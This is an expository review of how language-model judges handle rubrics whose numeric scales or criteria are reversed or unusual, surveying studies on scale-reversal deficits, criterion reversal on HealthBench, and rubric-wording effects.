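# Language-model judges grading by inverted or idiosyncratic rubrics

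## Judges, rubrics and the ways a rubric can depart from ordinary standards

Developers routinely use one language model, called the judge, to grade another's writing. They give the judge a response and a rubric (the written criteria for the grade), and it returns a score or a verdict. Developers use these grades to rank models on leaderboards and, increasingly, as the reward when training new models with reinforcement learning. Nearly all rubrics reward qualities that most readers want, such as accuracy, clarity and answering the question. A few reward something else, and it is much less clear that a judge will follow them.

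Suppose a history teacher wants practice essays for her pupils to correct. Each essay should fill a page on the French Revolution, read well, and contain exactly three planted factual errors. She has one model write a few hundred candidates and a judge model score them by this rubric: 5 for a fluent essay with exactly three errors, fewer points the further the count is from three, and 1 for an essay with no errors. One candidate is entirely accurate. Another dates the fall of the Bastille to 1798, places Louis XVI's execution at Versailles, and makes Robespierre a general. The second essay earns a 5 under the rubric and the first earns a 1, though almost anyone grading them as ordinary history essays would rank them the other way round. If the judge reverts to ordinary standards, the teacher gets a stack of accurate essays. If the scores are also used to train the model that writes the essays,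 that model learns to write accurate essays instead of ones with three errors.

### How a judge turns a rubric into a number

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, describe a judge as a base model plus a prompting strategy. There is no separate grading mechanism. The developer assembles a prompt from the task, the response, the rubric and an instruction on how to report the result. The model continues the text, and a short program extracts the grade from the continuation. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, print a typical prompt. It contains a story, the criterion "Logicality" with a one-sentence definition, descriptions of five levels that run from a story full of absurdities to one that fits common sense throughout, and a request for a number from 1 to 5. A prompt like this is the judge's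 only source of information about what the rubric's writer wants. Everything else comes from the model's training, including when the Bastille fell and what a good essay looks like.

A judge can give the whole response a single score, as in the teacher's rubric. It can also answer a list of pass/fail questions, one per criterion ("Does the essay contain exactly three factual errors?", "Is the grammar sound?"), or compare two responses and choose one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gradual shift from single overall scores towards checklists of yes-or-no items. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses 48,562 such items, all written by physicians.

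A reward model also grades responses, but developers train it to do so, usually on many pairs of responses in which a person or an AI system preferred one to the other. The standard kind reads the task and the response, without a rubric, and outputs a score. The preferences in its training data determine what counts as good, so a teacher who wanted planted errors would need new training data, whereas with a judge she could edit a paragraph of the rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) describes the rubric as inducing an evaluator, so that changing the rubric while keeping the same judge model produces a different measuring instrument. This may not hold in practice, and the same doubt applies to some newer reward models that take a rubric as input.

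Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to train a model, called the policy. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. If the rubric is a checklist, a program first adds up the passes, often with weights. RaR, one of the schemes in the survey by Chen and colleagues, sorts criteria into mandatory, important, bonus and penalty items for this purpose. In the basic arrangement, the policy receives only the total, so the teacher's intent affects it only through the judge's interpretation of the rubric.

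### Four departures

People use the phrase "grading by an inverted or idiosyncratic rubric" for several quite different set-ups. These require different things of a judge, and doing well at one is only weak evidence of doing well at the others.

| Departure | One-line rubric | What a faithful judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Scale reversal | "Rate the essay's accuracy, where 1 is excellent and 5 is poor." | Keeps its opinion of the essay and reports the mirrored number |
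| Criterion reversal | "Pass the essay only if it contains a factual error." | Fails the accurate essay that it would pass under "no factual errors" |
| Unconventional task | "Pass the essay if it does what the task asked", where the task asked for three errors | Passes the essay with three errors and fails the accurate one |
| Idiosyncratic preference | "Prefer the essay with fewer adjectives, whatever else differs." | Picks the barer essay even if the other reads better |

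Reversing a rubric's scale does not change what counts as a good essay. German schools, for example, use 1 as the top grade. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) change "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", keep the criteria the same, and convert the new scores back by subtracting them from six. A judge that follows the level descriptions ends up with the same score as before, but one that habitually gives good work high numbers does not. It misuses the scale without misjudging the essay, because it gives an excellent essay a 5, which converts to 1, the lowest score.

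Criterion reversal keeps the scoring scale the same but rewards the opposite quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) holds the conversation and the response fixed and reverses the criterion, so a judge that follows the criterion should flip its verdict. Its example criterion, from a medical conversation, requires an answer to name a standard second-line class of drug and a correct starting dose. If the reversed version requires an *incorrect* dose, an answer that gives no dose fails both versions, and a judge that applies them correctly will not flip. A correct judge must flip only when every possible answer meets one criterion or the other, as with "contains an error" and "contains no error".

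In the unconventional task, the rubric itself may be ordinary. The criterion may simply be whether the response follows the instruction, which is about the most common criterion in use. The instruction is what's unusual, and the judge has to define success by it. An answer key can have the same effect. If a developer tells the judge to grade by a deliberately false key, the correct grade for a true answer is a fail.

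Idiosyncratic preferences differ from all of these because they don't oppose any ordinary standard. Few readers, for example, have an opinion about how many adjectives an essay should contain. A judge that ignores such a rubric will tend to produce scores unrelated to it, whereas a judge that ignores a reversed criterion produces scores that reward the opposite of what was intended. The difference is considerable for a model trained on those scores.

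The teacher's request combines an unconventional task, a rubric that inverts accuracy, and an ordinary demand for fluent prose. The inversion is only partial, since an essay with nine errors is bad by both the usual standard and hers. Real requests are often mixed like this, so results from experiments that completely reverse the usual standard may not apply to them.

### Default standard, default reversion, rubric fidelity

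A judge can grade without a rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues had models score responses using a generic prompt that asked only for quality, from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). A judge's *default standard* is the notion of a good answer behind such scores. *Default reversion* means scoring by that standard where the rubric requires something different. It can be partial: a judge might give the error-filled essay a 3, which is higher than it would get with no rubric but lower than it earned under the rubric. *Rubric fidelity* is the degree to which the judge's scores follow from the rubric it received. All three terms describe only scores, so using them assumes nothing about what happens inside the model.

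Some related measures sound like rubric fidelity but capture less. Kim and colleagues call a judge semantically faithful if it gives the same scores under rubrics that mean the same thing. A judge could do that while ignoring every criterion, as long as it reads the numbering and reports its default opinion in whichever direction the scale runs. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses "schematic adherence", the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion-by-criterion scores can account for. The paper cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low value is a bad sign because the overall verdict then depends on something outside the listed criteria. A high value is less informative because the judge can still misapply the criteria. If it marks the teacher's "three planted errors" criterion low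 because the essay has errors, then adds everything up correctly, it will have perfect adherence despite getting the grade backwards.

Not every wrong grade is a reversion. A judge that takes 1798 for the right date misses an error it should have counted, and better knowledge of history would prevent the mistake. In other cases, the rubric does not settle which essay wins. Suppose the teacher lists "three errors" and "fluent" as separate criteria with no weights, and one essay has the errors while the other has the fluency. The rubric then favors neither essay. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner anyway without declaring the extra premise.

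One test gave judges the result on each criterion, without the response text that they might misread, and told them to declare a winner only if one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and never to go by majority. Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off handled all the clear cases correctly, but they picked winners in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 conflicts, where each response was ahead on some criterion. In all 577 choices that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, the model picked the response that was ahead on more criteria, which the rule forbade. On a related test, configurations with reasoning enabled broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning therefore largely fixes the failure to follow a stated rule, though it cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. A judgment counts as reversion to ordinary standards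 only if the rubric determines an answer and the judge gives the ordinary one instead.

### Why agreement on ordinary rubrics cannot reveal reversion

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its grades with those of human raters. Kim and colleagues observe that such comparisons assume the judge followed the rubric. Suppose two judges grade history essays by the rubric "pass if there are no factual errors". The first applies it, while the second ignores it and passes any essay it considers good, which for history essays means much the same thing. Both agree with the raters on, say, 85 essays out of 100. If the criterion is then exactly reversed and the raters regrade the essays, the first judge can still agree with them on about 85, but the second gives the same verdicts as before and so agrees on only 15. The original agreement rate could not distinguish the two judges. If a judge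 ignores the rubric completely, the more often it agrees with raters under the ordinary rubric, the less often it will agree with them under the reversed one.

Murugadoss and colleagues compared judges' scores with human annotations across eight datasets and 34 criteria, varying how much of the rubric the judge saw. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the annotators was 0.414 with a generic prompt, 0.468 with just the name of the criterion, and 0.469 with the full rubric, so the definitions and level descriptions added only 0.001. Murugadoss and colleagues take this to mean that the model's prior idea of quality already matched the raters', which seems right. But a judge would produce the same figures whether it read the full rubric carefully or skipped everything after the criterion's name. The models tested are now old, but the test would have this weakness with any model. The rubric's text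 mattered more on two collections of stories with some less conventional criteria, such as surprise, where it raised the judges' correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340.

To tell whether a judge is applying the rubric or ordinary standards, we need a test on which the two give different verdicts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to mark answers by a supplied key, then replaced the key with a wrong answer of the same type. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o marked 98.5% of cases correctly with the genuine key and GPT-5 marked 97.6%. With a randomly swapped key, GPT-5 still scored 95.3%, but GPT-4o fell to 49.8%.

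That last figure needs careful interpretation because a judge that marked purely from its own knowledge would score close to zero, rejecting the answer that matched the false key and accepting the true one. A judge that rejected both would score 50%. Across judges, scores fell most on answers that matched the swapped key, so GPT-4o was probably failing false answers it had been told to accept more often than it was passing true answers it had been told to reject. Lee and colleagues also tried keys that contradicted the original answer but matched the judge's own mistaken belief, and with these the gap between genuine and swapped keys nearly vanished. The judges could evidently carry out the procedure but went wrong when the key contradicted what they took to be true.

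Zeng and colleagues had found something similar with pairs of responses. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the response that followed the instruction in 93.5% of pairs drawn from existing preference data, but in 73.1% of pairs where the other response looked more polished. Some of that drop comes from how they selected the pairs, since they kept those that ChatGPT-based judges tended to get wrong. Even so, judges that had scored about the same on earlier test sets scored differently on theirs.

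A judge can also agree with many human labels without understanding the criterion. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of responses, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets. They also had seven judges assess whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, and edited the claims to see whether the verdicts changed. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected them, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have. This test is stricter than measuring agreement, but it too keeps the criterion fixed and varies the response, so a judge whose default standard happens to match the criterion could pass without reading the rubric.

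Low agreement is no easier to interpret. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges disagreed with human labels mostly where a level's meaning depended on something outside the text, such as the population of learners whose essays the raters had in mind. Following such a rubric to the letter will therefore make a judge disagree with the raters. The paper also lists shared training habits and a reluctance to award top marks as possible causes, and its data cannot separate them.

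## When the numbers are reversed but the criteria stay the same

Renumbering a rubric is the mildest of the four departures. Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on it. Each judge graded every response three times, first with the ordinary rubric, then with the numbers reversed, then with the ordinary rubric again. Apart from the scale, the prompts were identical, character for character.

To compare the passes, Kim and colleagues convert each reversed score back to the ordinary scale:

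converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

This gives the subtraction from six on a five-point scale, and from 11 on a ten-point one.

A judge might give an essay 4, or "good", under the ordinary rubric. With the numbers reversed, "good" is 2. If the judge gives 2, the score converts to 4 and the two passes agree. If it gives 4 again, the score converts to 2, and the same essay is now rated weak. If it gives 1, the score converts to 5, which is only one point off but is still a mismatch because only exact agreement counts.

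*Flip agreement* is the share of responses on which the ordinary score and the converted score match. Even a judge that read the scale perfectly would fall short of 100%, because judges do not always reproduce their own scores. The repeated ordinary pass measures this inconsistency through *floor agreement*, the share of responses that get the same score on both ordinary passes. The *floor-normalised deficit* is floor agreement minus flip agreement. A judge that repeats its score on 95 of 100 essays but matches it on only 80 after the reversal has a deficit of 0.15.

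All seven judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word and so should in principle repeat itself. But their floor agreement ranged from 0.643 to 0.977.

A 3 on a five-point scale is still a 3 when the scale is reversed, so a judge that ignores the scale's direction will appear consistent on any response it scores in the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided the extremes and clustered their scores near the centre. For such judges, the deficit will understate the failure to follow the reversed scale.

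### What the seven judges did

The five benchmarks involve different kinds of grading. SummEval consists of news summaries, which the judges graded for coherence, consistency with the source and relevance. BiGGen-Bench has 2,780 responses, with a separate rubric for each task. MT-Bench contains conversations, which the judges graded from 1 to 10. JudgeBench and RewardBench consist of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, but the judges scored each response separately. The table gives the deficits that Kim and colleagues found.

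| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
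| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and exactly zero in the other. In 30 it exceeds 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as the smallest difference of practical interest, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval lies above zero. Deficits are comparable only within a column, because a ten-point scale offers more ways to miss an exact match than a shorter scale does.

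A larger model is not reliably better at grading with reversed numbers. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family on four of the five benchmarks, though only by 0.011 to 0.030.

Flip agreement alone is badly misleading for Gemma-4-31B. On SummEval, Gemma had the second-highest flip agreement of the seven judges, at 0.808, just behind gpt-5.4 at 0.819. But Gemma agrees with itself almost perfectly on repeated runs, with a floor of 0.977, while gpt-5.4's floor is 0.862. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by 0.169 for Gemma and only 0.042 for gpt-5.4. Ranked by this deficit, Gemma falls from second place to sixth. On MT-Bench, Gemma had both the highest flip agreement and the largest deficit.

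The remedy for a wrong score depends on the cause. Averaging several runs of gpt-5.4 would remove much of its inconsistency, but running Gemma several times with the same scale would reproduce the same directional error.

To test whether gpt-4o-mini is just less consistent on a reversed scale, which it rarely encounters, Kim and colleagues added a second reversed pass on a subset of SummEval. The two ordinary passes agreed on 90.2% of scores and the two reversed passes on 86.6%, but an ordinary and a reversed pass agreed on only 65.0%. Inconsistency on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the disagreement between ordinary and reversed scores.

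### Mostly slips, seldom inversions

In their audit, Kim and colleagues also ran the second reversed pass on all four open-weight judges and compared each kind of two-pass average with the known labels. The differences they found imply that Gemma's two reversed passes picked the better response about 2.7 percentage points more often than its two ordinary passes. This suggests that Gemma's deficit of 0.222 does not mean it got the scale backwards for about a fifth of the responses in RewardBench.

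Across the four open-weight judges and the three benchmarks with pairs, the reversed passes were never more than 0.75 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. Accuracy would have fallen much further if inversions were common. Suppose a judge ranks 85 pairs in 100 correctly and then inverts 22% of its scores at random. When it inverts one score of a pair, it gets the order right about half the time, and when it inverts both, it reverses the order. Its accuracy would drop to roughly 70%. So most of the mismatches must be small shifts, such as a 4 that becomes a 5, or shifts that move both responses' scores in the same direction.

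That comparison did not include gpt-4o-mini, so the reassurance doesn't apply to that model. On BiGGen-Bench, its rankings of the four systems under the two scales had a correlation of only 0.286, where 1 would mean the same order. Four systems are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this, but reversing the scale did change which system came first for two of the seven judges.

The deficits also varied by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with the article. On BiGGen-Bench, theory of mind (working out what another person knows or believes) was among the three worst capabilities for six judges, while grounding, which also involves checking against supplied material, had the smallest average deficit, 0.040. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges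 rely less on the numbers' usual meaning when they have something external to check against. This is plausible, but gpt-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and safety had the second-largest deficit overall despite fairly explicit criteria. A proper test would rewrite the rubrics while keeping the tasks the same.

### Averaging the two directions

Neither direction of the scale is obviously the right one, so Kim and colleagues propose using both. Their method, *bidirectional anchor averaging*, converts the reversed score to the ordinary scale and averages it with the ordinary score. An essay that gets a 4 on the ordinary scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5, ends up with 4.5.

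Compared with a single ordinary pass, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. The gains were small. A typical one raised Qwen3.5-122B's rank correlation with the SummEval raters from 0.348 to 0.369. On the pairwise benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and in nine of them the confidence interval excluded zero.

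But averaging an ordinary pass with a reversed one might help simply because it uses two passes. It also produces half points, which break ties between responses and can raise measured accuracy even if the judge reads the rubric no better. Kim and colleagues therefore compared this mixed pair with two ordinary passes and with two reversed ones, for the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two ordinary passes by 2.84 points but two reversed passes by only 0.19, so most of the gain came from the reversed scale itself. Averaging the two directions makes grades depend less on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it takes twice the computation and there is little evidence that it makes the grades better.

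Nor can averaging rescue a judge that pays no attention to direction. If such a judge gives a response 5 both times, the second score converts to 1 and the average is 3. If it gives another response 2 both times, the average is again 3. In between, suppose a judge ignores the reversal on a fraction *q* of responses and otherwise follows it. The expected average for a response with ordinary score *s* is then

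3 + (1 − *q*)(*s* − 3)

With *q* at 0.2, a 5 averages 4.6 and a 1 averages 1.4. If *q* is the same for all responses, their average scores stay in the same order but move closer together. If the judge ignores the reversal more often for some kinds of response, the order can change.

### Order, labels and favourite numbers

A reversed scale can cause a judge to make errors for more than one reason. On BiGGen-Bench, Kim and colleagues kept the score labels and swapped the descriptions attached to them. If the prompt lists the levels from 1 to 5, the description of an excellent response moves from the bottom of the list to the top. A judge that tends to choose later options would then do worse, even if it had no associations with the numbers themselves.

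Some judges do favor particular positions in a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a five-level rubric as a multiple-choice question and shuffles the levels so that each score appears equally often in each position. A judge without a positional habit should then choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. Changing only the order of the levels changed which response came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position can't explain all of the reversal deficit, however, because GPT-OSS-120B chose positions almost evenly in these tests but had a positive deficit on every benchmark in the reversal audit.

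Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order and the labels of the score levels separately. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1, without changing what each number meant, changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench and 46.2% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. Letter grades from E to A changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and Roman numerals changed 16.5%. These figures include the judge's ordinary inconsistency, so the true effects are probably smaller. When the reordering changed one of GPT-4o's scores, the score moved by only about 1.2 levels on average, and the model's correlation with human raters rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Li and colleagues recommend trying a descending list or letter grades, but advise against a random order, which tended to hurt accuracy.

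They found that sample answers with a score attached influenced the judges more strongly. When the prompt included an example labelled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the response under review a similar score. With a sample labelled 5, the judges did not drift towards the sample's score in the same way, and they reached some of their highest correlations with human raters. The history teacher might well add a sample essay to explain an unusual rubric, and she would do better to choose one that earns full marks.

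Judges also tend towards certain numbers regardless of what they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking five small open models for a random integer within the scoring range. An unbiased model would give each integer the same probability. Llama and Prometheus, which was trained specifically to judge, tended towards the highest number, Gemma towards both ends, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1. A judge biased towards 5 inflates its grades on an ordinary scale and deflates them on a reversed one, which is enough to produce a deficit.

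Their correction multiplies the probability of each score by

(uniform probability ÷ probability in the random-number test)^λ

and rescales the results to add up to one. The strength λ comes from a small set of responses with human ratings. Suppose a model on a five-point scale produces 5 in 40% of its random draws, twice the uniform 20%. With λ at 1, the correction halves the probability of a 5 before rescaling.

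The method works best when the random-number prompt also describes the grading task. On sentence similarity, that version raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.619 to 0.715, but most of the gain came from Llama, which went from 0.075 to 0.470. The other four gained about 0.02 on average. On helpfulness ratings, the average barely moved, from 0.130 to 0.138. The numbers a model favours in random draws are evidently an imperfect guide to the ones it overuses when grading. Most of the judges gave far too many 3s for helpfulness but had not favoured 3 in the random draws, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

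Some of these habits come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate translations from 0 to 9, before and after that training. The raw models' scores were spread out, while the trained models' scores clustered around 8, even for language pairs where human ratings were distributed quite differently. The trained models still usually agreed better with the human raters, presumably because the raw models followed the instructions poorly. If the scale were reversed, an 8 would mean what a 1 normally means, so a judge that kept giving 8s would rate nearly every translation as bad.

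More detailed criteria do not seem to help. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 16 scales that differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale, though some of that movement is ordinary inconsistency, as in Li and colleagues' figures. Adding a rubric with several scored dimensions changed the average sensitivity to the scale by less than 0.01. More reasoning reduced it slightly in the open models. The worst case was toxicity on scales that ran below zero, where models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" even though the prompt defined it as the middle of the scale.

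### A misread scale is not a preference for good essays

A judge with a deficit of zero can follow the reversed numbering but might still mark down the teacher's error-filled essays, and one that has trouble with "1 = excellent" might follow her rubric well, since its top mark is still 5.

Reversed numbers and reversed criteria are easy to confuse in an experiment. A scale on which 5 means "many factual errors" and 1 means "none" could be an ordinary accuracy scale with the numbers reversed, or a rubric from someone who wants errors. The judge's task is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the user subtracts the score from six afterwards. If a judge gives an accurate essay a 5, it may have slipped into its usual numbering or reverted to its usual idea of a good essay, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A pass/fail verdict has no numbers to misread,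 so reversing a pass/fail criterion is a cleaner test of whether a judge will reward what it would normally penalise.

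## When the criterion itself is reversed

Bagaria and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 medical conversations sampled from HealthBench, with responses collected from two small open models, Gemma and LLaMA. Mistral-7B, another small model, rewrote a criterion for each conversation so that it rewarded the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged each response twice, once by the original criterion and once by the reversed one. Qwen was the only judge, so the separate results for Gemma and LLaMA show how it graded each model's responses.

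If the reversals were exact, a judge that applied both versions correctly would change its verdict every time. Qwen changed its verdict on 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of LLaMA's. It may have applied a fixed standard for good medical answers, whatever the criterion said.

The unchanged verdicts are a reason to doubt this. A judge that reverted to ordinary standards would pass an accurate history essay under both "contains no factual errors" and "contains a factual error". Qwen rarely passed the same response under both versions, doing so in 8 of 1,000 cases for Gemma and 31 of 999 for LLaMA. Almost all the unchanged verdicts were double fails, where Qwen failed the response under both versions (824 for Gemma and 646 for LLaMA). Reversion can produce a double fail if the answer is poor by ordinary standards, and models this small write many poor medical answers, but a double fail can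 also be the correct result.

### Responses that fail both versions

Two criteria are *contradictories* if every response meets exactly one of them. They are *contraries* if no response can meet both but some responses meet neither.

"Contains an error" and "contains no error" are contradictories, so every answer meets exactly one of them. In the earlier medical example, "gives the correct drug dose" and "gives the incorrect drug dose" are contraries, because an answer that gives no dose meets neither criterion.

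Suppose that 22 responses in 100 give the correct dose, 10 give an incorrect one and 68 give none. A perfect judge would flip its verdict on the 32 that give a dose and fail the other 68 under both criteria, which is almost exactly the LLaMA result. When the two criteria are contraries, a perfect judge's flip rate is the share of responses that meet either one.

Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning was reversed in the rubric pairs, but they do not report how many were exact contradictories. Mistral may also have made some criteria harder to meet while rewriting them. Asgari, Ying and colleagues found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) that models asked to review a rubric tended to add their own requirements. After one such review of a hand-written rubric for security reports, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Reversing a criterion is a different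 task from reviewing one, but any requirement added in the reversal would produce more double fails.

Contraries can't be the whole explanation, though. The following table compares the counts with what we would expect if Qwen's two verdicts on each response were unrelated. For Gemma, Qwen passed 5.1% of responses under one version of the criteria and 13.3% under the other. If the verdicts were unrelated, it would pass about 7 in 1,000 responses under both versions (5.1% × 13.3%).

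| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma, observed | Gemma, if unrelated | LLaMA, observed | LLaMA, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both | 824 | 823 | 646 | 644 |
| Passes both | 8 | 7 | 31 | 29 |
| Changes | 168 | 170 | 322 | 327 |

A perfect judge given two contrary criteria would never pass the same response under both. A judge that graded only by its own idea of a good answer would tend to pass the same responses each time, so the "passes both" row could reach 51 for Gemma and 101 for LLaMA. Qwen's counts fit neither pattern. Across the whole sample, its verdicts under the two versions are almost unrelated. Two opposite tendencies might be cancelling out, with Qwen following some reversals and reverting to its own idea of a good answer on others, and the counts of double passes are too small to rule out a weak tendency in either direction. But the flip rates alone are not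 evidence of a preference for good medical answers.

They aren't much evidence of criterion-following either. The test has no independent record of which responses met which criterion, so it counts every change of verdict as correct, even when both verdicts were wrong. A judge that passed one response in ten at random would change its verdict 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), slightly more often than Qwen did on Gemma's responses.

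Some of Qwen's changes are probably noise. Kim and colleagues measured their judges' inconsistency by repeating the ordinary pass, but the HealthBench experiment has no such repeat. Bagaria and colleagues report using a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries. At that setting a model chooses words with some randomness, so the same prompt can easily produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next.

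LLaMA's responses passed 10.1% of the time under one version of the criteria and 28.3% under the other. The paper does not label the two figures, but the lower one probably belongs to the original criteria, since Qwen failed LLaMA's responses about 88% of the time on the main HealthBench set. If so, exact reversals, correctly applied, should have raised the pass rate from about 10% to about 90%. A rise to only 28% suggests that the reversed wording had some effect, but that either many of the reversals were contraries rather than exact reversals or Qwen often failed to apply them.

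### Reversing the response instead

In a companion experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Mistral wrote two answers for each of 500 conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it, and Qwen judged both by the original criterion. In the 493 usable pairs:

- Qwen passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 186 (37.7%).
- It did the reverse in 88 (17.8%).
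- It passed both in 107 (21.7%).
- It failed both in 112 (22.7%).

The paper's text gives the share of unchanged verdicts as 39.6%, but the counts in its table add up to 219 of 493, or 44.4%.

The intended verdicts are known here because each answer was written either to meet the criterion or to violate it. Qwen passed 59% of the answers meant to meet it and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If it judged each answer independently with that accuracy, it would get both right in about 36% of pairs, close to the 37.7% observed. Some of the apparent errors may be the fault of Mistral, which wrote the answers, since a 7-billion-parameter model won't always meet a clinical criterion when asked to. Bagaria and colleagues also checked these pairs by hand, but they acknowledge that faulty responses and ambiguous criteria may have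 contributed.

A judge this weak on ordinary criteria would do badly on reversed ones even if it had no preference for good answers. If Qwen can barely tell whether a response recommends the right dose, it will struggle to apply a rubric that rewards the wrong dose, simply because it lacks the skill. Failing a reversed criterion is clear evidence of default reversion only when the judge handles the ordinary version well.

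Better graders also struggle with HealthBench, partly because physicians disagree about how to grade it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared graders with physicians on a small set of the English conversations. The graders' balanced F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, was between 0.667 and 0.674, while physicians scored only 0.728 against one another. Anyone running a reversal test on this benchmark should account for that level of disagreement before attributing errors to the judge.

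Strong judges can also be stricter than human experts. In *MAM-AI* (2026), GPT-5 graded 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already labelled, and it marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than they did. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found the same on Chinese medical rubrics, where GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, against 51.0% and 54.3% for two groups of experts. Such a judge will fail some responses under both the original and the reversed criterion, even when the reversal is exact. In a reversal experiment, this would look like a failure to apply the reversed criterion.

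### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the response. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model built for biomedical text, on about 43,000 HealthBench criteria and Qwen's verdicts. On held-out criteria, its balanced accuracy was 80.1% for verdicts on Gemma's responses and 81.7% for LLaMA's, compared with 50% for guessing. For verdicts on the responses of two medically trained models, it was 86.7% and 88.1%.

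The signal does not depend much on the choice of classifier. Three other language models gave similar results, and even a simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than always guessing the more common verdict. A classifier trained on one version of HealthBench also beat chance on a harder version. Criteria that Qwen failed were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails".

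The judge may be reacting to the wording of a criterion and paying too little attention to the response. Bagaria and colleagues raise this concern but say that the probe does not establish a cause. A less worrying explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most responses to a question about a rash will meet "suggests seeing a doctor if the rash gets worse", while few will meet "names the correct drug, dose and length of treatment". Anyone who had graded a few hundred answers could predict many verdicts from the criteria alone, even if the judge were perfectly careful.

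Asgari and colleagues show how large this effect can be. In their main task, an AI agent inspects a simulated cloud system and reports its security problems. They planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. Hand-written checks passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports, while model-generated checks passed only 2% to 8%. The generated checks required content the task never asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The three Claude judges they tried were usually right that this content was missing, and they agreed to within a few points on the same checklists. Someone who saw only the checklist could predict nearly every verdict on a correct report. Asgari and colleagues cite the HealthBench probe as consistent with their view that the rubric mostly determines how strict the grading is.

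We could separate the two explanations by training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If the text of the criteria predicted those verdicts equally well, the probe would be measuring the difficulty of the criteria. If it predicted Qwen's verdicts much better, the case that Qwen relies on wording would be stronger. Bagaria and colleagues did not run this comparison. They offer the two reversal experiments to rule out difficulty, but those experiments have the problems described above.

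The probe probably doesn't explain the double fails. Qwen tended to fail criteria that contained words like "not" and "incorrect", and Mistral's reversals presumably added many such words. But if these words determined the verdicts, reversed criteria should have passed less often than the originals, and with LLaMA's responses they probably passed more often.

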